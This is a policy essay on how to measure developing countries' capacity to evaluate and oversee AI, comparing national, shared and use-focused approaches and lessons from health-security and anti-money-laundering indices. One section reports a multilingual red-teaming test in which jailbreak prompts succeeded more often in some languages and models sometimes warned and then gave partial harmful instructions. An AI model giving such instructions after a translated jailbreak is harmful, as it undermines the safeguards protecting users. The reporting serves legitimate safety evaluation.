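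Eswatini has started by building skills at home. It has launched a standards centre that aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Such a centre could do useful work on products already on sale, but to assess an unreleased frontier model independently, it would need the developer to give it access.

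Access is less of an obstacle when developers publish their models' weights, as China's DeepSeek does. Iida and colleagues also mention K2 Think, an open model from a university in the United Arab Emirates. With 32 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a single good server. A regulator that downloaded such a model could test it indefinitely, remove its safeguards and keep the results private. For these models, the main constraints are staff and computing power. For unreleased or closed models, hiring more staff would help much less until the government had an agreement with the developer or a law it could enforce. An assessment therefore needs to cover both access and skill, but none of the three instruments records what access a government has had.

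### What the makers set out to measure

These instruments were designed for a different purpose, so it would be unfair to fault UNESCO or Oxford Insights for not including an indicator of pre-release access. Most governments will buy and use AI far more than they test frontier models, so a general readiness assessment can reasonably concentrate on buying and use. UNESCO also published its questionnaire in 2023, when the first AI safety institutes were only just starting.

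This defence is weaker for the *Global Index for AI Safety*, since assessing safety risks is part of its subject. But the index came out in February 2025, when all the institutions on its list were less than 16 months old. Only nine of the 40 countries had one, so a staff count would have been zero for the other 31. In the foreword, Yi Zeng, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, says the index is meant to help countries recognise their own deficiencies and learn from each other, not to sort them into good and bad performers.

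Membership of the network may also be an early sign of capacity. Joining gives a small team contacts in larger institutes, methods it doesn't have to invent and a reason to ask its finance ministry for money. Published results can take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023, and its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of work. A younger team in Nairobi with far less money could be making progress without having published anything.

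Kenya's membership is therefore some evidence that the government takes frontier risks seriously, and most governments in its region have not gone as far. But membership should earn less credit than the capacity it may lead to. Oxford Insights could give Kenya some points for joining, more for a funded team and the most for a completed evaluation. Kenya could then raise its score by hiring its first testers.

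## Whether each country needs its own frontier evaluators

An index should give its highest marks for evaluating frontier models only if countries like Kenya should be running such evaluations. Some researchers want African institutions that can test models by their own standards. Others want countries to pool their few specialists. A small state might prevent more harm by checking how its hospitals, banks and ministries use AI than by testing models at all. Each position would lead an index maker to count something different.

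### The case for national evaluators

Foreign evaluators may not look for the problems that matter most in another country. Evaluators in London are unlikely to know how a mobile money scam in Nairobi usually starts, or which mixture of Kiswahili and English would convince a victim. A government without its own evaluators also has to rely on developers or foreign governments to judge whether a model is safe, and both have their own interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which represents the United States in the international testing network, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for sound measurement, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Most government bodies would do the same, so other governments can reasonably want to check the results.

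Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, make a detailed case for local control. They argue that African evaluators often lack control as well as resources. Evaluators can translate prompts and grade answers without having any say in what the evaluation tests, how it is scored or whether it is repeated. More computing power on the same terms would not give them that say. They define independent evaluators as those who can reach and publish their own judgements, run and repeat their own tests, and keep working after a project ends.

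Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed an evaluation but relied on others for computing power or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their definition, since a team that cannot run tests does not count as independent.

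Neither project needed much computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition, and a South African study of sentiment analysis had no external funding. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone break into a bank would be much harder. Still, the projects show that African teams can run useful evaluations with few resources when they choose a narrow question.

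Adan and colleagues want evaluation institutions in Africa to have long-term funding, dedicated computing power and control over their priorities. They want international collaboration to build this capacity instead of replacing it, but they do not claim that every country needs its own institute.

On this view, an index should count the evaluators a government employs and the tests they have run themselves. Counting participation in joint tests would be misleading. For example, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test, but a lead institute ran those tasks. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any joint test, though they caution that the published reports may leave out some of what participants did.

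### The case for sharing

Specialists are scarce, and developers sell the same models everywhere. If twenty countries each tested whether a model could write malware, they would repeat nearly the same work, and most would do it less well than one strong institute. Even a rich country cannot test everything. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, argues in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* that no single party can cover all the world's languages and cultures. It wants a consistent testing method so that countries can "rely on each other's results".

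How much sharing saves depends on how much of the work is specific to each country. If s is the local share of the work and n countries divide the rest between them, then

shared work / separate work = s + (1 − s)/n.

Suppose a thorough test takes 1,000 working days. Twenty countries testing separately would spend 20,000 days. If a tenth of the work is local and the countries share the rest, the total falls to 2,900 days, and each country has to supply 100 days of local work. If half is local, the total is 10,500 days, and each country's local work takes 500 days, which is more than two full-time jobs for a year. Sharing saves work in both cases but replaces far fewer national staff in the second.

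The main arrangement for testing models jointly is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Kenya joined in 2024. Its members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one below the high-income threshold.

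In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to perform at its best during a test. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. If the network is moving from joint tests to shared methods, it will be less useful to countries that have nobody to apply those methods.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) argues for regional sharing, citing economies of scale in training people and in computing platforms. It proposes an annual conference and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. The centre would analyse risks to digital systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. The proposal does not say that the centre would test models, but a regional centre would be a sensible place to test them in languages that cross borders, such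 as Kiswahili and Hausa.

UNESCO's Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities connects regulators rather than evaluators. It was launched in Bangkok in June 2025 (Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*) and brings together bodies responsible for AI, data protection and cybersecurity. UNESCO has promoted it in Gabon (SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa*). A data protection authority could use the network to ask a counterpart abroad how it examined a similar product. But advice from abroad may not be enough, because UNESCO's report on its work with the Dutch supervisor describes building supervisory capacity as an "institutional transformation".

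The United Nations' proposals mostly concern the capacity to use and develop AI. The Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) defines a minimum capacity made up of computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. A country could reach this minimum without having anyone who can test a model for safety. According to the report, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, so most of them are probably a long way from having teams of frontier evaluators. In February 2026 the Secretary-General called for a $3 billion global fund for AI, according to GDN Online.

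Developing countries are better represented in a separate network for building AI capacity. Brazil, Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Vietnam are among the 14 countries that have nominated institutions to it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatories. If these groups eventually produce conflicting safety results, small states will have to decide which to trust.

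An index based on sharing should count the agreements that entitle a regulator to see test results and how often the regulator has used them, for example by requesting a report or citing one in a decision. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) recommends that regions recognise each other's testing tools, but argues that real inclusion means enabling developing countries to "genuinely evaluate models, regulate procurement", build datasets and get access to computing power.

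### The case for overseeing use

A small state has little influence over how a company in California trains a model, but it can decide whether its own tax office buys one. Much of the harm it can prevent comes from how local organisations choose and use models. A hospital might use a general chatbot to calculate doses, or a welfare office might use a model to reject applicants without letting them appeal. A model that passed every frontier evaluation in London could still cause these harms. Procurement officials, data protection authorities and health or banking regulators may already have powers over these organisations, which they can use for ordinary AI as well as frontier models.

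The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, comes closest to being a prominent supporter of this view. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the panel's July 2026 report as saying that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" and not individual outputs. However, the passage is about the targeting and amplification of content, and developers abroad make many of the design decisions.

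The panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building suggests that countries can avoid many risks by building narrow systems for specific tasks or adapting open models, provided that frontier models have effective safeguards before and during their use (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). It also advises testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services (Boechat, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems Suiting their own needs*, 2026).

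According to The Next Web (2026), the panel nonetheless warned in July that poorer countries might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and it called for stronger independent evaluation.

Overseeing use also has limits. A procurement office has no control over a fraudster abroad or someone who uses a model to attack a country's payment system. People also use chatbots that their government did not buy. Boechat reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI between April and June 2026. For these risks, a government needs to know what the models can do.

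An index built on this view should count completed reviews of AI systems in use and record what changed as a result. Counting the bodies responsible for such reviews would not be enough, even in rich countries, because most OECD members have such a body but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment, according to OECD figures that Boechat cites.

### How much of the risk is local

The case for national evaluators is stronger the more risks differ between countries. The best direct evidence comes from a test that the international network carried out in early 2025. Singapore's institute led the test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

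The participants started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated these into the other nine languages, producing over 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages had only a partial set. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language checked the labels and overrode those they disagreed with.

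On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the result for every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English one. This supports sharing evaluations between countries, since a test in one language gives a fair idea of how safe a model is in another.

Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The Korean team looked at 127 cases where the models' answers differed in content between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in the other 29. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. On privacy, however, both models did worse in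 English than in some other languages.

These differences are between languages, and countries often share a language, so Tanzania could use most of a Kiswahili test from Kenya. Tests that depend on a country's law are harder to share. Canada's team pointed out that copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired there in 2016, so complying with a prompt meant to test for copyright violation would be legal in Canada.

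The test shows much less about local threats. Its prompts were mostly translations, so it measured whether the same dangers varied between languages and could not detect a type of fraud that exists only in Kenya. The network's later test of AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), came closer because it included Kenya's own fraud tasks. It covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with a separate part on cybersecurity. But the participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the test is weak evidence of how large the local risks are.

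Both tests show that shared evaluation still needs local people. In the multilingual test, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In one Kiswahili case, it failed to recognise a refusal that began "Sorry, I can't". Adan and colleagues note that automated judging in the agent test was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The multilingual results come from single runs with few reviewers, and both models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. But UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes the United Nations panel's November 2026 work, still reports that people can bypass safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data.

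### Whether countries would see the full results

A government that relies on shared tests needs enough detail to act on the results. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not say which results belong to which model. In Kiswahili, the models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them could not tell from the report which was safer.

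The network published the prompts, and anyone can download both models, so a regulator with a technical employee could rerun the test and find out. This would not work for a closed model or a test with secret prompts.

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but also for "selective disclosure". It would withhold test questions about biological or chemical weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks, because they could help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which makes the test useless.

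Evaluators could publish a summary of their results and share the rest in confidence with regulators that can protect it. A regulator outside the network would need an agreement to receive the unpublished results, and even membership may not guarantee access. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the test of agents or reuse the materials it had helped create. An index should therefore distinguish agreements that provide full results from those that provide only a summary.

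### Using shared results without specialists

Even with complete results, a regulator needs more information to decide what to do. Suppose a health ministry learns that a model answered 85% of test prompts acceptably in Kiswahili. It still has to find out whether the prompts resemble what patients ask, whether the chatbot's vendor has added its own safeguards, and whether the vendor has since switched to a newer model. The vendor can answer the last two questions, but someone in government has to know to ask and be able to judge the answers.

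This work requires fewer people than a full evaluation programme. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. A ministry could begin with a few hundred questions from real patients and two nurses to grade the answers.

Extra computing power would not substitute for these skills. Adan and colleagues describe a Barcelona-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound that used scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, yet African institutions did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation rather than hardware.

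Not every country with specialists runs its own tests. Canada, which has an AI safety institute, translated prompts and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the joint tests. It may have chosen to specialise, which is less risky for Canada than for a country without an institute because Canada has people who can judge the results it receives.

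Most developing countries therefore probably don't need a team that can evaluate every frontier model, but they do need a few people who can read an evaluation critically, repeat part of it in a local language and relate it to the AI products sold in their country. The smallest states could share these people through a regional body. An index that counted only full evaluation teams would give nearly all developing countries a zero, including any whose regulators already had two or three such specialists.

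## How oversight capacity could be measured directly

Regulators need people who can use the results of evaluations, whether their country runs its own or relies on shared ones. An assessor can check for this by counting a regulator's resources (inputs), reading records of its past work (activity), or setting it a task and judging the work (performance).

### Inputs, activity and performance

Inputs include filled specialist posts, the budget for testing, and access to computing power and models. They are the easiest things to measure because regulators already have the figures, so most of the work is in checking them. A government can inflate its figures by changing job titles, borrowing engineers from a ministry for the week of the survey, or announcing a budget that the finance ministry never releases. Assessors could make this harder by requesting payroll records from two dates a year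 apart and asking which system each specialist last examined.

Activity records cover requests for information, audits and enforcement decisions. An assessor has to read some of the case files as well as the totals, which might take a week per country. A regulator can inflate the totals by sending a hundred form letters, splitting one audit into five or picking the simplest systems to examine. A low total might mean that the regulator is weak, that the country uses little AI, or that companies behave well because they expect an inspection. A better measure is how many of the country's ten most consequential AI systems the regulator has examined, and what happened after each examination.

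In a performance test, an outside panel gives the regulator a problem whose answer the panel already knows. This might be a small model with hidden faults, or a file on an invented incident, with user complaints, system logs and a misleading vendor explanation. Public health has a similar practice called proficiency testing, in which a reference laboratory sends coded samples to other laboratories and compares their results with the known contents.

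A performance test measures skill most directly, but it takes much more staff time. If three employees spend two weeks on the task and the panel spends ten days preparing and grading it, the test takes 40 working days per country, or 4,000 for a hundred countries. A regulator could cheat by hiring consultants for the test or rehearsing on an old case, so the panel would need to write new cases for each round and question the staff about how they reached their conclusions. Even if no one cheats, only activity records can show whether a company would give the regulator access to a real system, or whether a minister would let it act on what it found.

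### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Public health researchers have compared a readiness index with real outcomes, which nobody has done for AI oversight. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, published it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit in late 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

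The first comparisons did not support the index. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 OECD members on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to mid-May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, which had tied for 35th in the world on the index, came first. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to do worse. However, the data were rough enough to give New Zealand a recovery rate of 124%.

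*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the index alongside the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization assessment. The two sets of preparedness scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.37 with COVID-19 deaths. The close agreement between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is therefore weak evidence that either one predicts results.

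Early death counts were seriously flawed because countries with good laboratories and death records find more of their COVID-19 deaths. The results also depended on when deaths were counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores on the index went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but with lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55).

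Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age across 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, for 2020 and 2021. They then calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age).

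A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many excess deaths as we would expect if each age group had died at the American rate. The age adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess mortality from 0.11 to −0.39. Higher scores still went with lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues controlled for income per person.

According to the GHS Index website, the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower mortality than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 between preparedness and the mortality ratio is weaker than this suggests. If both measures follow a bell curve, the better-prepared of two randomly chosen countries would have the lower mortality ratio about 63% of the time.

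The result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues found it with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but could not reproduce it with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more heavily on reported deaths. But the institute fills gaps in the records partly from other characteristics of each country, which might create some of the correlation. Some members of the team also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

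Other large studies have been less favourable. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, adjusted infection and fatality rates in 177 countries for age, income and other factors, and found no meaningful link between these rates and the GHS Index or WHO's scores. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were all associated with fewer infections. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the index may mostly reflect broader differences in countries' institutions and resources. AI readiness scores have the same problem with wealth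 and state capacity.

In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the indicator for a country's epidemiology workforce had a correlation of only −0.11 with mortality, too weak to distinguish from zero, while the figure for government effectiveness was −0.60. This is a reason for caution about measuring AI oversight capacity by counting specialists, though less so if the outcome is closer to the specialists' own work. Pandemic deaths depend on the behaviour of millions of people, but whether a regulator finds a fault in a credit model depends largely on who examines it.

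Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics judge these indices by the wrong standard. The indices are meant to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary but not sufficient" for a good response, since leaders can fail to use the capacities their country has. This is a reasonable defence of a weak correlation between scores and outcomes, but the indices' makers still have to show that the capacities are necessary, for example by checking whether countries without them rarely do well. An AI assessment would need similar evidence that regulators without specialists rarely find serious faults.

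*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) links better preparedness to more complete counts of infections and deaths. Counts of AI incidents, such as those in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, probably have the same bias, with better-prepared countries recording a larger share of their incidents.

### Peer review and separate ratings

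WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) relies on visits as well as documents. WHO launched it after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 to assess the capacities that the International Health Regulations require of countries. Taking part is voluntary. A government first assesses itself, then a team of outside experts visits, discusses the evidence with officials and agrees scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). Bollyky and colleagues note that WHO designed the scores as benchmarks for national action plans, not for comparing countries. About 100 countries had completed an evaluation by April 2021. That month, WHO found no correlation between the scores and COVID-19 outcomes.

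For AI, the visit is the most useful part to copy. Engineers from another country's regulator could spend a few days with a team and ask to see its last audit. They would quickly notice if the only person who understood the audit had left. Stoto and colleagues also say that governments use the results to direct help from donors, which gives a ministry a reason to admit gaps but could also lead it to exaggerate them.

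The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, rates countries' laws and results separately. Its assessors rate a country's compliance with each of 40 recommendations on a four-level scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate how effective the system is in practice, from high to low, on each of 11 outcomes. One of these outcomes concerns supervision, and assessors look at evidence such as inspections, penalties and changes in how banks behave. A country can therefore be rated well on its supervisors' legal powers but poorly on how they supervise in practice.

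Rating legal compliance and effectiveness separately would suit AI oversight well because a strong law could not make up for weak practice. For legal compliance, an assessor could ask whether a regulator may demand a developer's test results. For effectiveness, the assessor could ask what the regulator received the last ten times it demanded them. Assessors could give each of the five parts of oversight capacity both ratings and publish them without averaging.

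FATF's method is expensive because a full evaluation takes more than a year and requires experts from several countries. It also relies on judgement, so two teams might disagree about whether supervision is "moderate" or "substantial". Governments can prepare for an evaluation visit by opening many cases shortly beforehand, which is a reason to ask for several years of records.

### The Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard

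The most developed plan for a new AI assessment in developing countries comes from Levy Yeyati. In November 2025 he proposed an Adaptive AI Readiness Index for Latin America and the Caribbean, and by March 2026 he was calling it a scorecard. The November version has three parts:

- foundations that every country measures, such as digital infrastructure, skills and the quality of institutions
- modules that each country selects to match its priorities, which are innovation, economic transformation, social resilience and development
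- adaptive capacity, including whether institutions learn from evidence and can manage a crisis

Governments would choose the scorecard's weights after consulting businesses, civil society and others. The scorecard would track a country's progress towards its own goals without ranking it. Levy Yeyati also wants to keep it separate from lending decisions, so that governments have less reason to improve their scores for show. For comparisons between countries, he proposes a companion composite index, but it would reuse data from existing indices and so would probably have the same gaps in data on regulators' staff.

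He planned a 12-month pilot with volunteer countries, supported by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), the regional bank CAF and ECLAC. These bodies would give technical help but not score the countries. The project would then expand to 30 to 50 countries in its second and third years.

The IDB approved US$600,000 for the work on June 17, 2026, and its *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) lists the work as under way. DevelopmentAid's *Technical Assistance for the Design and Piloting of the Adaptive AI Readiness* (2026) reports that a contract to design and pilot the scorecard, budgeted at US$120,000, was open to consulting firms later that month and has since been awarded. No pilot results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

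None of the sample indicators in Levy Yeyati's November version counts technical staff in regulators. The closest is the "frequency of independent audits of high-risk AI systems", which measures activity. Another covers whether ethics frameworks or impact assessments exist and are enforced. These are better than asking only whether a strategy exists, but they belong to the optional material on inclusive AI. A government with a weak regulator could choose the innovation module instead and report how many AI researchers had moved to the country.

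The indicators are only examples, so the consultants could still add a staff count, most naturally to the foundations that every country has to measure. The IDB's stated objectives make that addition less likely, because they concern obstacles to developing and adopting AI and do not mention oversight.

### Two countries with the same readiness score

Suppose two invented countries, Marenia and Tolvia, both score 52 on a readiness index. Marenia has published an AI strategy and set up an AI authority with a generous budget and access to a state data centre, but all eight of its evaluator posts are empty. Tolvia has no strategy, but its central bank and data protection authority together employ six of the eight evaluators they need and have completed five audits in the past two years.

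An assessor first scores each input as a percentage of what the country needs. Marenia gets 0 for staff, 100 for budget and 100 for computing power. Tolvia gets 75, 60 and 50. Averaging these scores puts Marenia ahead, 67 to 62, although it has nobody to use the money or the computers. Taking the lowest of the three gives Marenia 0 and Tolvia 50, which better reflects what their regulators could do now.

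For activity, the assessor awards 25 points for each stage a regulator has reached at least once in two years: obtaining information about an AI system, completing an audit, ordering a change and confirming the repair with a second test. Marenia's lawyers sent companies 40 requests for information and received some answers, so Marenia scores 25. Tolvia sent only 12 requests but reached all four stages, so it scores 100. The scale is crude because one finished case earns full marks, but counting requests would have put Marenia far ahead of Tolvia.

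Finally, a panel gives each country a model with ten hidden faults. Marenia's lawyers spot one in the documentation. Tolvia's evaluators find seven.

| Measure | Marenia | Tolvia |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness score | 52 | 52 |
| Inputs, average | 67 | 62 |
| Inputs, lowest | 0 | 50 |
| Activity | 25 | 100 |
| Hidden faults found | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten faults are enough to separate these two countries but not to rank similar ones. If the faults are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 40% to 90% for a regulator that finds seven of the ten, and about 2% to 40% for one that finds a single fault. A panel should therefore report broad levels of skill rather than claim that a regulator that finds seven faults is better than one that finds six.

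The separate results also show a donor what to pay for. Marenia needs salaries that will attract evaluators, while Tolvia most needs computing power.

### Objections to direct measurement

Most countries have never reported these figures. Oxford University's Blavatnik Index of Public Administration left out the Global Survey of Public Servants, which collates staff surveys from 28 countries, because none of the survey's comparable measures had recent data for more than nine countries. A global ranking based on direct measurement would have the same problem. But a donor choosing between fifteen countries needs data only on those fifteen, and assessors could start with governments that volunteer. As with UNESCO's assessments, the volunteers would not be a representative sample.

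Regulators cannot publish files on open investigations, and a performance test is useless if the answers leak. But too much secrecy stops governments from learning how to improve. The Blavatnik Index excluded the United Nations' E-Government Development Index because that index's questionnaire is not public, so a country cannot work out how to raise its score. A testing panel could publish its marking criteria and old cases while keeping current cases secret. For activity records, assessors could read confidential files in the regulator's office and publish only the totals.

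If a small regulator has two specialists and both spend two weeks on a performance test, it loses 20 working days, or a little under 5% of their year. That is tolerable once, but the same office may also have to answer questionnaires from UNESCO, the World Bank and the OECD. Regulators could fill in a short form on staff and budgets every year and have their case files reviewed every two or three years. Performance tests could be less frequent still, and countries that share evaluators could take one together. Ideally, the panel would go through the missed faults with the staff afterwards, so that the test also served as training.

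Publishing a regulator's test results could advertise its weakness. A company with a badly tested product might prefer to sell it where the regulator has just found only one fault in ten. Ministers may also refuse to take part if they expect a humiliating result. FATF's experience suggests that public criticism can harm a country but also prompt reform. It put South Africa on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the government had worked through an agreed list of improvements. Banks treat grey-listed countries with more caution. No AI assessment could impose such a penalty, which would be hard to justify for a poor country's first attempt at oversight.

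Assessors could give the detailed results to the government first and publish a broad rating a year later, which would leave time to fill posts. Permanent secrecy would protect the public less than it seems to, because companies that sell AI in a country already know whether its regulator ever asks them difficult questions. It would mainly keep that information from citizens and donors.
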